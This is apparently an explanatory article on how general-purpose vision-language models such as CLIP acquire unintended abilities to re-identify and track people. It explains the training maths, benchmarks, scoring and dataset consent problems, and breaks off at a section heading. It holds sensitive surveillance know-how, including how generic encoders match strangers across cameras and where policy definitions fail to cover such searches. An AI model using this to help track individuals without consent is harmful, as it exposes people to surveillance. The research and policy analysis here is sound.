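# Unintended re-identification and tracking abilities in general-purpose vision-language models

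## Recognising a person: the tasks, the models and what is prohibited

Vision-language models are AI systems trained on images and text together. Some compare a picture with a sentence, and others answer questions about a picture in a chat. Developers train them to describe and search images, and mostly not to recognise individuals, but some can still tell that two photographs show the same person. Laws and the providers' own terms restrict how people may use this ability.

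Police investigators with a large amount of camera footage may want to find every appearance of a particular bag or car. Instance search software lets them supply a picture of the object and get back the other images in which that same object appears. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) found that such software, though intended for objects, also works on people. An operator who supplies a picture of the bag's owner gets back the owner's other appearances, with some errors, even when the last round of training used only video from which the researchers had removed every person.

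### Four tasks

"Recognising a person" covers at least four different jobs, and a model may do well at one and badly at another.

Person re-identification (re-ID) means finding further images of the same person. The operator starts from one image, the query, and the software ranks a collection of images, the gallery, from most to least similar to it. This does not require the person's name. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification* (Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas, 2026) describes the task as working out whether observations from separate cameras, with no shared field of view, belong to one individual. An older survey, *Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016), adds the condition that the people in the test do not appear in the training data, which makes the task hard. A dog-breed classifier, by contrast, only has to sort dogs into breeds from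 its training set.

Face verification checks whether two face images show the same person, as an automated passport gate does. The software only computes a similarity score, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which the two faces count as a match.

Naming means giving the name of the person in an image. It needs no second image, but the model must already have linked that face to that name. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CLIP, an influential image-and-text model from OpenAI, using photographs of celebrities and a list of possible names. CLIP picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100, and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000. It had learned the link from names in its training data. A model cannot learn the link from captions that contain no names. The makers of one public collection of captioned pictures had replaced celebrities'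 names with general words such as "actor", so *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) added pictures with named captions before training models on it. Success at naming celebrities is therefore poor evidence that a model can name strangers, whose names appear in no caption.

Tracking means following one individual through a video or across cameras, and it needs a sequence of images. Within a single shot, a tracker can rely largely on position, because a person in one frame stands close to where they stood a moment earlier. Re-ID can't use that cue. According to Zheng and colleagues' survey, re-ID grew out of multi-camera tracking, in which early systems combined a person's or a vehicle's appearance with timing and the geometry of the cameras. The term "person re-identification" appeared in 2005, in work on people who leave a camera's view and come back. In 2006 another group matched 44 people across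 three cameras by appearance alone, and Zheng and colleagues date re-ID as a separate task from that work.

Following someone across a town requires tracking while the person is in view and re-ID each time they reappear. A tracker that never loses a pedestrian in a single shot may fail completely once the pedestrian turns a corner. *CHIRLA* (2025), a benchmark for both skills, therefore scores short-term tracking separately from recognition of a person who left the scene and reappeared much later.

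### How a vision-language model is built

All four tasks depend on the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding.

CLIP is the standard example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, and nobody labelled the pictures by hand. To get variety, they looked for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, which included the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles and so presumably the names of many famous people.

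Training used two encoders, one for images and one for text. At each step the program took a batch of N image-text pairs and computed an embedding for every image and every text. It then compared every image with every text in the batch, which gives N × N combinations. N of these are true pairs. The other N² − N are false ones, and with the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, there are just over a billion of them. The program adjusted both encoders so that true pairs became more similar and false pairs less so. This is contrastive training. If s(i, j) stands for the similarity of image i and text j, the quantity to minimise for image i is

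−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and τ is a scaling number that the program also learns. The fraction is close to 1 when an image resembles its own caption far more than anybody else's, and the loss is then close to 0. The program computes the same quantity for each text against all the images and averages the two.

The formula compares images only with texts, so nothing in it requires two photographs of the same stranger to have similar representations. If they do, it must be because the features that help match a picture to its caption (hair, build, clothes, perhaps the face) also tend to persist across photographs of the same person.

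SigLIP, a later encoder that many recent models use, still trains on image-text pairs but uses a different loss function, as *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) notes. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 70 encoders and describes training methods that include learning from images alone, reconstructing images, and imitating another encoder. None of these methods requires anyone to label who is in the picture.

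A chat model adds a language model to the encoder. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts. The encoder divides the image into patches and produces an embedding for each one. A small network, the projector, converts these embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question together, as if both were text. In the paper's largest system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, has the same layout, with CLIP as its encoder. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, whereas the makers of most current models adjust the encoder and the language model together.

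As Yang and colleagues point out, the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If it discards the details that distinguish two people, the larger language model cannot recover them, however well it handles language.

The reverse does not hold, since embeddings can contain information that never appears in an answer. The two ways to test a model for re-ID can therefore give different results. A researcher can compare the encoder's embeddings directly, or put both pictures into the chat and ask the model to compare them. The developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, for instance, explains how to send several images in one request for comparison. Lee and colleagues found that their 743-billion-parameter system, which had trained only on single images, was very weak at working with several. On eight general multi-image tasks, it scored 39.6% with the images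 and 37.8% without them. They then trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of judging visual similarity, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. The score on that task rose from 57.8% to 84.4%, so the encoder had apparently already been supplying the necessary information.

### Comparing two embeddings

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b it is

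cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per image. Real embeddings are much longer. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) gives 768 numbers for the smaller CLIP models and 1,024 for the larger. In our example, photograph A shows a woman at a station entrance and has the embedding (3, 4, 0). Photograph B shows her on the platform and has the embedding (4, 3, 0). Photograph C shows another passenger and has the embedding (0, 3, 4). Each embedding, treated as a vector, has length 5, because its squares add up to 25. To find the similarity of two photographs,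 we multiply their embeddings number by number, add the products and divide by 5 × 5. For A and B this gives (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, and for A and C it gives (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. A search that starts from A therefore correctly ranks B above C.

A figure of 0.96 may come from the woman's face, her red coat or the station's lighting, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

### Two scores

Researchers score face verification on genuine pairs, which show the same person twice, and impostor pairs, which show two different people. The threshold determines which pairs the software accepts. In the station example, it accepts A with B but rejects A with C at a threshold of 0.9, and accepts both at 0.4. A low enough threshold would accept every genuine pair but also every impostor pair, so a fair comparison between models has to hold the rate of one kind of error constant.

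The true match rate at a 1% false match rate is the share of genuine pairs a model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 1% of impostor pairs. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a common test that Sony and colleagues also use, has 3,000 pairs of each kind. The researcher lowers the threshold until 30 impostor pairs, or 1%, are accepted, and then counts the genuine pairs above the same threshold. If there are 2,400, the true match rate is 80%. A 1% false match rate is fairly strict for a single comparison, but in a search through pictures of 10,000 strangers, the same threshold would accept about 100 of them.

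Re-ID produces a ranking, so it needs a different score. The simplest is rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the top result is correct, but it ignores every result below the top one. *Person Re-identification Meets Image Search* (2015) argued for a fuller measure, mean average precision (mAP), because each query in its dataset, Market-1501, had 14.8 true matches on average, and a search that finds only one of them has not done very well.

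It builds on precision at rank k, written P(k): the share of the top k results that are true matches. For one query with M true matches in the gallery, average precision is

AP = (1/M) × the sum of P(k) over every rank k that holds a true match

For example, a gallery has five images, two of which show the person in the query, and the software ranks those two first and third. At rank 1, one result out of one is correct, so P(1) = 1/1. At rank 3, two out of three are correct, so P(3) = 2/3. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the second match had come last, average precision would have been (1/1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70, but rank-1 accuracy would not have changed. mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. If a second query scored 0.50, its mean with the original 0.83 would be 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

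These formulas assume that the gallery contains the person. In a real search it may not, and the software will still return a ranking of strangers, so someone has to judge whether the top result is the right person, which is verification. *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020) therefore treats re-ID as both tasks.

### Prohibited and unbidden

Laws and providers' terms prohibit or restrict some uses of re-ID in some settings, not the ability itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. They also forbid real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which roughly means picking people out live, at a distance, by their bodily features. OpenAI reserves the right to grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions.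 The European Union's AI Act bans similar practices, which, according to OpenAI's summary for its customers, include building face databases by indiscriminate scraping and, with exceptions, live identification by the police.

These descriptions are a poor fit for much of what a re-ID system does. A search through last week's recordings does not happen in real time, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that European law counts matching people by clothes and build as biometric identification.

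An ability is unbidden when it arises in a model trained with neither identity labels nor the objective of recognising individuals. Researchers use a related term, overlearning, for when a model learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside its training objective. Unbidden abilities are easy to miss because nobody asked for them, so there is no obvious reason to check. Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2021 that general models can have many capabilities that become "clear only after testing for them".

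By this standard, CLIP's ability to match two pictures of a stranger is unintended. Its ability to name celebrities is a doubtful case, because a caption that contains a name works much like an identity label, regardless of who wrote it or why. The instance-search software is also a doubtful case. Its training included a recognition objective, which was to give two views of the same car similar embeddings and two different cars dissimilar ones, but nobody asked for this ability to extend to people.

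CLIP's ability to match strangers is unintended, even though its training pictures include plenty of people. The claim that a model's training data contained no people is a separate one, and it is often weaker than it sounds, because removing people from a dataset removes them from only one stage of training. Nguyen and colleagues removed people from the videos they used for fine-tuning, but the main versions of their models had already been trained on other data, which in CLIP's case included web pictures with people in them. To claim that an ability arose without any exposure to people, a researcher has to start from an untrained network, and Nguyen and colleagues also did this for CLIP's architecture.

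## Re-identification benchmarks and what their scores mean

Testing a model for re-ID requires pictures of people already labelled by identity, and these take a lot of labour to produce. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced MSMT17, one of the largest such datasets, in *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification*. They ran a detector over 180 hours of video from campus cameras to cut out the pedestrians. Three people then spent two months labelling the cut-outs.

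Because of that cost, researchers reuse the same few sets. In the table, an image is a cut-out of one pedestrian.

| Set | People | Images | Cameras | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | 32,668 | 6 | Outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University |
| CUHK03 | 1,467 | 28,192 | 2 per person | Campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 1,812 | 36,411 | 8 | Duke University |
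| MSMT17 | 4,101 | 126,441 | 15 | A campus, indoors and outdoors, on 4 days in one month |
| DeepChange | 1,121 | 178,407 | 17 | A residential block, over 12 months |

The figures for Market-1501, MSMT17 and DeepChange come from the papers that introduced them: *Scalable Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015), Wei and colleagues, and *DeepChange* (Xu and Zhu, 2021), respectively. The figures for CUHK03 and DukeMTMC-reID come from Wei and colleagues' comparison of datasets, but other published counts differ. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) lists 14,097 images for CUHK03, almost exactly half of Wei and colleagues' figure, probably because CUHK03 supplies its cropped images in two versions, one drawn by hand and one produced by a detector. Balasubramanian used the detector's version, which is harder because the detector sometimes misplaces the frame, so two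 scores on CUHK03 may not come from the same test. He also counts 1,404 people in DukeMTMC-reID rather than 1,812, leaving out 408 who appear in only one camera and so can't be matched across cameras.

The datasets differ in difficulty for reasons that the counts don't show. Market-1501's six cameras all stood in front of the same supermarket, and their fields of view overlap, so two of them could film a shopper at almost the same moment. MSMT17 includes both indoor and outdoor scenes, and its lighting changes between morning, noon and afternoon. DeepChange was filmed over a year in which temperatures ranged from −30°C to 35°C, and the people in it change their clothes and often their hair.

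Other datasets test matching between different kinds of camera. SYSU-MM01, with 491 people, pairs colour pictures with infrared ones, and RegDB, with 412, pairs colour with thermal. Newer datasets are larger or cover conditions the older ones left out. *Multi-Modal Multi-Platform Person Re-Identification* (Ha, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides colour, infrared and thermal pictures of 1,930 people, and *NightReID* (2025) has over 53,000 colour images of 1,500 people, taken at night by a surveillance system.

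*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) describes the usual test sets for face verification. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 web pictures of 5,749 people. CPLFW is a variant in which the two pictures of a person show very different poses. CFP pairs frontal views of 500 celebrities with profile views. AgeDB has 16,516 pictures of 570 people, and its hardest standard test compares pictures taken 30 years apart. Many of the people in these sets are famous, so a model's training data may include pictures of them.

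### Where the pictures came from

In describing their datasets, neither Zheng, Shen and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues mention asking the people they filmed for permission. Xu and Zhu report permission to use the DeepChange footage for research only, but it came from the owner or authority behind the footage, not from the 1,121 people in it, who include schoolchildren and a baby. Xu and Zhu had to watch thousands of hours of video to become familiar with these people before they could label anyone.

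They also blurred the faces to protect privacy. The blur stops a viewer from recognising a stranger's face, but it gives little protection against re-ID, since the dataset is meant to get software to match these same people without their faces.

The pictures in LFW were collected from the web, a method that gives no natural point at which to ask the people pictured for permission. Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M, a much larger collection of celebrity faces, in a similar way and withdrew it in 2019. That same year, Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, the video collection used to make DukeMTMC-reID, and said that the researchers had not followed the terms of their ethics approval.

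Both withdrawn datasets are still in use. Balasubramanian tested 11 models on DukeMTMC-reID in January 2026, and MMReID-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for chat models, also draws on it. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel compared models with a face recogniser trained on MS-Celeb-1M. They also tested models on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, which measures racial bias using pictures from MS-Celeb-1M sorted into four groups. Withdrawal ended official distribution but did not remove the copies that laboratories already had or the datasets that others had derived from them.

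### Ranking a full gallery

In the traditional re-ID test, software searches a whole gallery for a person. In Market-1501, for example, Zheng, Shen and colleagues randomly split the 1,501 people into 750 for training and 751 for testing. For each test person, they chose one query image from each camera that had filmed them, which gave 3,368 queries. The software ranks the gallery for each query, and rank-1 accuracy or mAP measures how good the ranking is.

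The scoring ignores gallery pictures that show the right person but come from the same camera as the query. Two pictures from one camera may be taken a second apart and be nearly identical, so matching them would prove very little. DeepChange relaxes this rule by counting a match from the same camera if it comes from a different time and a different walk past the camera.

Galleries also deliberately include faulty images. A pedestrian detector sometimes cuts out a bush or half a person, and Market-1501 keeps 2,793 such mistakes as distractors, wrong answers that the software has to rank below the right ones. Zheng, Shen and colleagues supply another 500,000 distractors for a harder search.

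Random rankings score very low in this format. MSMT17's test has 11,659 queries and 82,161 gallery images, with fewer than 30 gallery images per person on average, so a random ranking would get an mAP well under 1. A score of 10 therefore shows some ability to tell people apart, though it would be of little use to an investigator.

The two scores can also differ widely. Xu and Zhu trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on DeepChange's training people and tested it on the others. Its top result was correct for 36.6% of queries, but its mAP was only 9.6. It often ranked one picture of the right person first but most of the others far down the list, presumably because many of them showed the person in other clothes. The top-result score is the relevant measure for finding a single fresh sighting of someone, and mAP is the relevant one for reconstructing a person's movements over a year.

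A high score may also depend more on the cameras than on the model. According to Wei and colleagues, the best rank-1 accuracy on CUHK03 had risen from 19.9% to 88.5% by 2017, but a model trained on CUHK03 reached only 2.0% on PRID, a small set with different lighting, resolution and backgrounds. Specialised models learn the conditions of their training set along with the people. A general model has usually had no training on the test set's cameras, so a fair comparison uses a specialised model that has not been trained on them either. Even if a specialised model scores higher under the conditions it was trained on, the general model may do better on other sets.

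Full-gallery ranking suits encoders because an encoder computes one embedding per image (93,820 for MSMT17's test set), and comparing embeddings takes only simple arithmetic. A chat model has to process both images together. Comparing every MSMT17 query with every gallery image in separate requests would take about 958 million requests, so researchers use smaller tests for chat models.

### Yes or no on a pair

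One such question is whether two pictures show the same person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel gave open chat models two face images and asked for a "yes" or a "no". They used 6,000 pairs from each face dataset, half showing the same person and half showing different people, and scored each model by its share of correct answers. They chose this format because researchers have long tested specialised face recognisers the same way, which makes the scores comparable. An earlier benchmark, FaceXBench, used some of the same datasets but asked multiple-choice questions that could involve several images, so its scores can't be compared with a face recogniser's.

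When half the pairs show the same person, random guessing scores about 50%, and a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores exactly 50%. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50.00% on all six face sets in the main comparison, which looks much more like a fixed answer than like guessing.

Accuracy also combines missed matches and false matches, which have very different consequences. On a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, a model that rejects every impostor but misses 20% of the genuine pairs scores 90%, and so does a model that accepts every genuine pair and 20% of the impostors. Used to search pictures of 10,000 strangers, the first model would return nobody, and the second would return about 2,000 people.

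Holding the false match rate fixed would expose the difference, but a bare "yes" has no threshold to adjust.

Even a fixed rate needs careful interpretation when verification becomes search. At a 1% false match rate, the search of 10,000 strangers returns about 100 wrong people. If the gallery also contains one picture of the wanted person and the true match rate is 80%, the search will return that picture too four times out of five. An investigator who picked one of the returned pictures at random would be right less than 1% of the time. Sorting the pictures by similarity would help, but a test on pairs does not measure how high the right one would rank.

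To get the expected number of strangers down to one, the false match rate would have to be 0.01%. LFW's standard test can't measure a rate that low because it has only 3,000 impostor pairs, which would produce an average of 0.3 false matches at that rate.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's results on the face sets also don't cover the leading commercial chat models, because the datasets' licences let them test only open ones.

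### One picture in four

MMReID-Bench uses a third format. Each question contains a query and four gallery images, and the model has to pick the one image that shows the same person as the query. Random guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has 4,142 queries, or 20,710 items when the gallery images are included.

The questions cover ten tasks:

- ordinary colour photographs
- sketches, as when a witness saw a suspect but no camera did
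- computer-generated people
- pictures taken from drones
- people partly hidden behind something
- people who have changed their clothes
- groups, where the model has to find the same set of people again
- written descriptions in place of a query image
- thermal images matched with colour ones
- infrared images matched with colour ones

All ten use the same template: the query, then the gallery, then a description of the task. For ordinary photographs, the description includes an instruction to examine appearance, clothing and pose. A model that matches two pictures by a red coat has followed this instruction, so the score doesn't by itself show that chat models recognise people.

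The benchmark's paper has appeared under two titles, and the benchmark has two names, MMReID-Bench and VP-ReID. The MMReID-Bench version has 20,710 queries and gallery images, while the VP-ReID version has 257,310. Both have ten tasks, but VP-ReID has two schemes for evaluating the models. A score on one version may not hold for the other.

### From four pictures to a crowd

The four-way format is easy to run and separates models that can do the task from models that can't. The better models score above 90% on some of the easier tasks, but these scores aren't comparable to the similar-looking scores that specialised models achieve on a full gallery.

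Take a model that picks the right picture 92.3% of the time. To do so it has to prefer the right picture to each of three distractors. Assume for the moment that the distractors are independent of one another and that all queries are equally hard. If p is the chance of beating a single distractor, then

p³ = 0.923, so p ≈ 0.974

The model beats any one distractor about 97.4% of the time. Market-1501's test half has 751 people, so a gallery with one picture of each would contain the right person and 750 others. The chance of beating all of them is

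0.974⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion (using the unrounded value of p). On these assumptions, a model that looks excellent among four pictures would practically never put the right person first in a modest gallery.

But queries are not equally difficult. A man in a yellow raincoat is easier to find again than a man in a dark suit. This variation has a large effect, always in the model's favour. Suppose that in 92.3% of queries the person is so distinctive that the model never confuses them with anyone else, and that it always fails on the rest. It would then score 92.3% whether it had to choose among four people or 751.

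Less extreme mixtures give scores in between. For example, a model that always fails on 7.4% of queries and beats each distractor 99.9% of the time on the others would score 92.3% among four pictures. Among 751, it would score about 44%, because the 1 in 1,000 risk of losing to each distractor adds up over 750 of them.

The same four-way score is therefore compatible with any accuracy in a large gallery from 2 in a billion to 92.3%. The upper limit holds because extra distractors of the same kind can only make the task harder. On its own, the score is almost no evidence of how the model would do there, so it can't support a claim that chat models are ready for surveillance, or a claim that they aren't.

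A more direct test is to enlarge the gallery and measure how fast the score drops. MMReID-Bench does this for 100 queries with colour photographs, increasing the gallery from five images to ten. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, fluctuated but stayed high throughout, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had lost 30% of its accuracy by nine images.

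## First view: the ability comes with general visual training

Whatever helps a model tell one dog or white van from another may also help it tell pedestrians apart. On this view, re-ID comes with good general vision, regardless of what the developers intended or left out of the training data. The evidence goes back to 2019, and the strongest evidence comes from a network trained on pictures that included no people.

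### Overlearning

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) introduced the term "overlearning". It defines an overlearned attribute as a sensitive attribute that is outside the training objective, is not a finer or coarser version of the labels, and is not correlated with them.

Song and Shmatikov's main example is a small network that they trained to classify faces as male or female, using 74,000 pictures of 500 people, shrunk to 50 × 50 pixels. The training labels gave only gender, and the network reached 98.8% accuracy. To test whether it had also kept information about identity, they took the output of its last internal layer, 64 numbers per picture, and trained a second classifier to identify from those numbers which of the 500 people was pictured. The second classifier was right 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the person with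 the most pictures.

Gender itself could explain only a small part of that gain. Knowing that a face is a woman's rules out all the men, but if nobody accounts for more than 1.42% of the pictures, then guessing the most-photographed woman for every woman and the most-photographed man for every man would be right at most 2.84% of the time. The remaining 31 points must come from information that the gender task didn't require.

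The same thing happened in tasks that didn't involve faces. A network trained to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes also revealed the specific type of scene 31% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Another, trained to estimate Twitter users' ages from their tweets, revealed a tweet's author from among 151 people 38% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

Another experiment bears on whether leaving people out of the training data helps. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then used a second classifier to infer race from the embeddings of test pictures showing four races. When the gender classifier was trained on mixed faces, the second classifier was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing. When the gender classifier was trained on faces of only one race (White, Black, Asian or Indian), the second was right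 between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time. The embeddings therefore revealed race almost as well when the gender classifier had no examples of racial difference to learn from.

These results show that the embeddings contain the information, but not that a model can do re-ID. The second classifier learned from labelled pictures of the same 500 people, with an average of about 59 each. An investigator looking for a stranger has one picture and no labels, and has to rely on pictures of the same person having similar embeddings without further training. Still, a small labelled set is enough to make use of the information. When Song and Shmatikov retrained the gender network to recognise identities, using 2% to 10% as much data as in the original training, it beat a new network trained on the same small set by 7 to 15 percentage points.

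To see where the extra information came from, they compared networks trained for gender with networks trained for identity. The early layers learned very similar features soon after training began. On the set of 500 people, even the late layers were similar. They conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards general features. To support this, they show that a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting state than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. They suspect that some tasks can't be learned without such features. Their attempts to censor the unwanted information had limited success.

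### Training on objects alone

Nguyen and colleagues tested the stronger claim that a model can learn to match people by training on objects. They used YouTube-VIS, a collection of short videos in which annotators outlined and tracked each object. Its 40 categories include people, animals and vehicles.

They made two training sets. The first had 92,941 images of 3,308 individual objects, apparently including its 1,792 people. The second had 92,954 images of 3,304 objects and no people. They randomly removed objects other than people from the first set to keep the sizes equal, so the comparison is between a model trained on many people and fewer objects and one trained only on objects. The validation data they used to tune training on the second set also had no people.

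The software cut each object out of its background before computing an embedding. For the tests, Nguyen and colleagues supplied accurate outlines of the people, so a model couldn't match two pictures because they showed the same wall or shopfront.

They used four architectures of similar size: CLIP, the older image network ResNet-152, and two designs from 2023, CAFormer and EVA-02. Each produced embeddings of 512 numbers and was trained with the same loss.

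### The multi-similarity loss

Wang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Similarity Loss with General Pair Weighting for Deep Metric Learning*, designed this loss for image search. Unlike CLIP's original loss, it compares images with images and uses labels that tell the program which pictures show the same object. For a batch of m images it is

L = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (1/α) log(1 + Σ_P exp(−α(s(i, j) − b))) + (1/β) log(1 + Σ_N exp(β(s(i, j) − b))) ]

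Each image i is the anchor in turn, and s(i, j) is its cosine similarity to image j. Σ_P runs over the anchor's hard positives, pictures of the same object that the model does not yet match well. Σ_N runs over its hard negatives, pictures of other objects that look too similar. The first logarithm gets smaller as the hard positives become more similar to the anchor, and the second gets smaller as the hard negatives become less similar. The number b sets a reference level of similarity, while α and β control how sharply each term changes as similarity moves away from that level.

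A picture's difficulty depends on the others in the batch. The program keeps a negative only if its similarity to the anchor is greater than that of the least similar positive minus a margin, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.1. It keeps a positive only if its similarity to the anchor is less than that of the most similar negative plus the same margin.

Suppose the anchor is a white van. Another picture of the same van has a similarity of 0.6 to it, and a picture of a different white van has 0.8. Both pictures pass the selection. With α = 2 and β = 50, which are Wang and colleagues' settings, and b = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, the same van contributes

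(1/2) log(1 + exp(−2 × 0.1)) = 0.30

and the other van contributes

(1/50) log(1 + exp(50 × 0.3)) = 0.30

so the anchor's loss is 0.60. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.4, neither picture passes the selection any longer, and the loss for this anchor drops to zero.

Because β is large, a hard negative with a similarity of 0.8 gets about 148 times the weight of one with 0.7. The loss therefore acts almost entirely on the closest look-alikes, and it pushes a white van's embedding away from those of other white vans far more than from a giraffe's.

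### The scores with and without people

The table gives Nguyen and colleagues' mAP for person queries. In each cell, the first number is for training with people and the second for training without them.

| Test set | CLIP | ResNet-152 | CAFormer | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 88.7 / 86.8 | 82.6 / 80.0 | 85.9 / 82.5 | 89.7 / 87.2 |
| CUHK03, hand-drawn frames | 34.7 / 33.8 | 26.0 / 23.4 | 29.5 / 27.5 | 38.3 / 34.6 |
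| CUHK03, detector's frames | 34.1 / 32.8 | 25.3 / 23.4 | 28.4 / 26.1 | 37.2 / 33.8 |
| Market-1501 | 26.3 / 23.5 | 23.7 / 21.6 | 25.8 / 24.1 | 30.7 / 25.8 |

Removing 1,792 people from the training set lowered the score in all sixteen comparisons, but by less than 3 points in twelve of them. The largest drop was 4.9 points, for EVA-02 on Market-1501. Training on people evidently helps a little with matching people, but removing those people would have done almost nothing to prevent re-ID.

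Nguyen and colleagues also tested CLIP without further training, and a model with the same architecture that they trained from random starting values.

| Test set | CLIP as released | Fine-tuned without people | From scratch without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 68.3 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| OVIS | 44.6 | 66.9 | 57.2 |
| CUHK03, hand-drawn frames | 22.9 | 33.8 | 19.6 |
| CUHK03, detector's frames | 21.3 | 32.8 | 18.5 |
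| Market-1501 | 14.7 | 23.5 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning on objects improved person matching on every dataset, although the fine-tuning data showed no people. On Market-1501, the score rose from 14.7 to 23.5. If matching objects and matching people required separate skills, I would expect the scores to fall, since specialising in one skill usually makes a model worse at the other.

Part of the gain may come from familiarity with cut-out pictures rather than a better ability to tell individuals apart. CLIP learned from ordinary web pictures, while the test pictures were cut-outs without a background. Fine-tuning on cut-out objects also gets the model used to cut-outs, which could by itself raise its scores on people. Testing the released CLIP on uncut pictures as well would have helped to separate the two effects.

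Balasubramanian tested CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on labelled people. After training on MSMT17, it scored 39.8 on CUHK03 with the detector's frames and 50.6 on Market-1501, both filmed with cameras it hadn't seen in training. The object-trained CLIP scored 32.8 and 23.5. The comparison is rough because the two papers prepared their pictures differently, but the object-trained CLIP seems to have achieved most of the specialised model's performance on CUHK03 and less than half on Market-1501.

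### A network with no people in its training

The fine-tuned models don't show whether training on objects alone is enough to produce the ability, because fine-tuning may only have strengthened what CLIP had already learned about people from the web.

The version trained from scratch avoids this problem. It was trained on fewer than 93,000 images, none of them of a person, and scored 78.4 on YouTube-VIS, 19.6 on CUHK03 with hand-drawn frames and 17.7 on Market-1501. It did better than the released CLIP on Market-1501 but slightly worse on CUHK03. Adding images of people to the from-scratch training changed the scores by 1.3 points on YouTube-VIS, 0.7 on Market-1501 and 0.5 or less on CUHK03, even less than it had for the fine-tuned models.

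The training set had no people, but it still contained animals, so the network saw bodies with heads, limbs and changing poses. Nguyen and colleagues also give no score for an untrained network or for a simple comparison of colours. Early re-ID systems relied on colour and texture, so some of the 17.7 may need no learning. A random ranking would score far lower, but it is too weak a baseline to show how much the training on objects contributed.

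An older experiment on faces supports the same view. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The resulting network showed no significant deficit in telling faces apart, and some of its units still responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than in a normally trained network. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that units in an untrained network already responded selectively to faces, and that training on 500 classes of pictures without recognisable faces made them less selective, which seems to conflict with the first result. But the relevant result for re-ID is the one on telling faces apart, because a unit can respond to faces in general without distinguishing one face from another, and a network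 can distinguish faces using units that also respond to other things.

### Matches from the same clip

The scores on YouTube-VIS are three or four times those on Market-1501, and much of the difference comes from how the videos were labelled. *Video Instance Segmentation* (Yang, Fan and Xu, 2019) describes clips of about 3 to 6 seconds, in which annotators marked objects in every fifth frame at 30 frames per second. Consecutive labelled pictures of a person are a sixth of a second apart. The labels don't link objects across videos, so every correct match for a query comes from the same clip, where the person has the same clothes and lighting and often nearly the same pose.

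Standard re-ID tests exclude matches from the query's own camera for this reason. A score of 86.8 on YouTube-VIS is better evidence that a model can track someone for a few seconds than that it can recognize them later on a camera in another part of town.

OVIS, the other video set, also takes its matches from within a clip, but its clips are longer and more crowded. *SyncVIS* (2024) gives an average length of 12.77 seconds, against 4.61 for the first edition of YouTube-VIS. According to *VITA* (2022), an OVIS training video contains 5.9 labelled objects on average, and objects of the same category in one video look almost alike. The first edition of YouTube-VIS has 1.7 per video, usually of different categories. The object-trained CLIP scored 66.9 on OVIS, 20 points lower than on YouTube-VIS, so even within a single clip its score fell when the clips were longer and had more overlapping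 and similar objects.

However, the same-clip problem doesn't explain why training on objects helped. If fine-tuning had only taught CLIP to spot near-duplicate frames, the gain should have been smaller on the sets that require matches across cameras. Relative to the starting score, the gain was larger on those sets, at 48% and 54% on the two versions of CUHK03 and 60% on Market-1501, compared with 27% on YouTube-VIS.

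### Why separating objects might separate people

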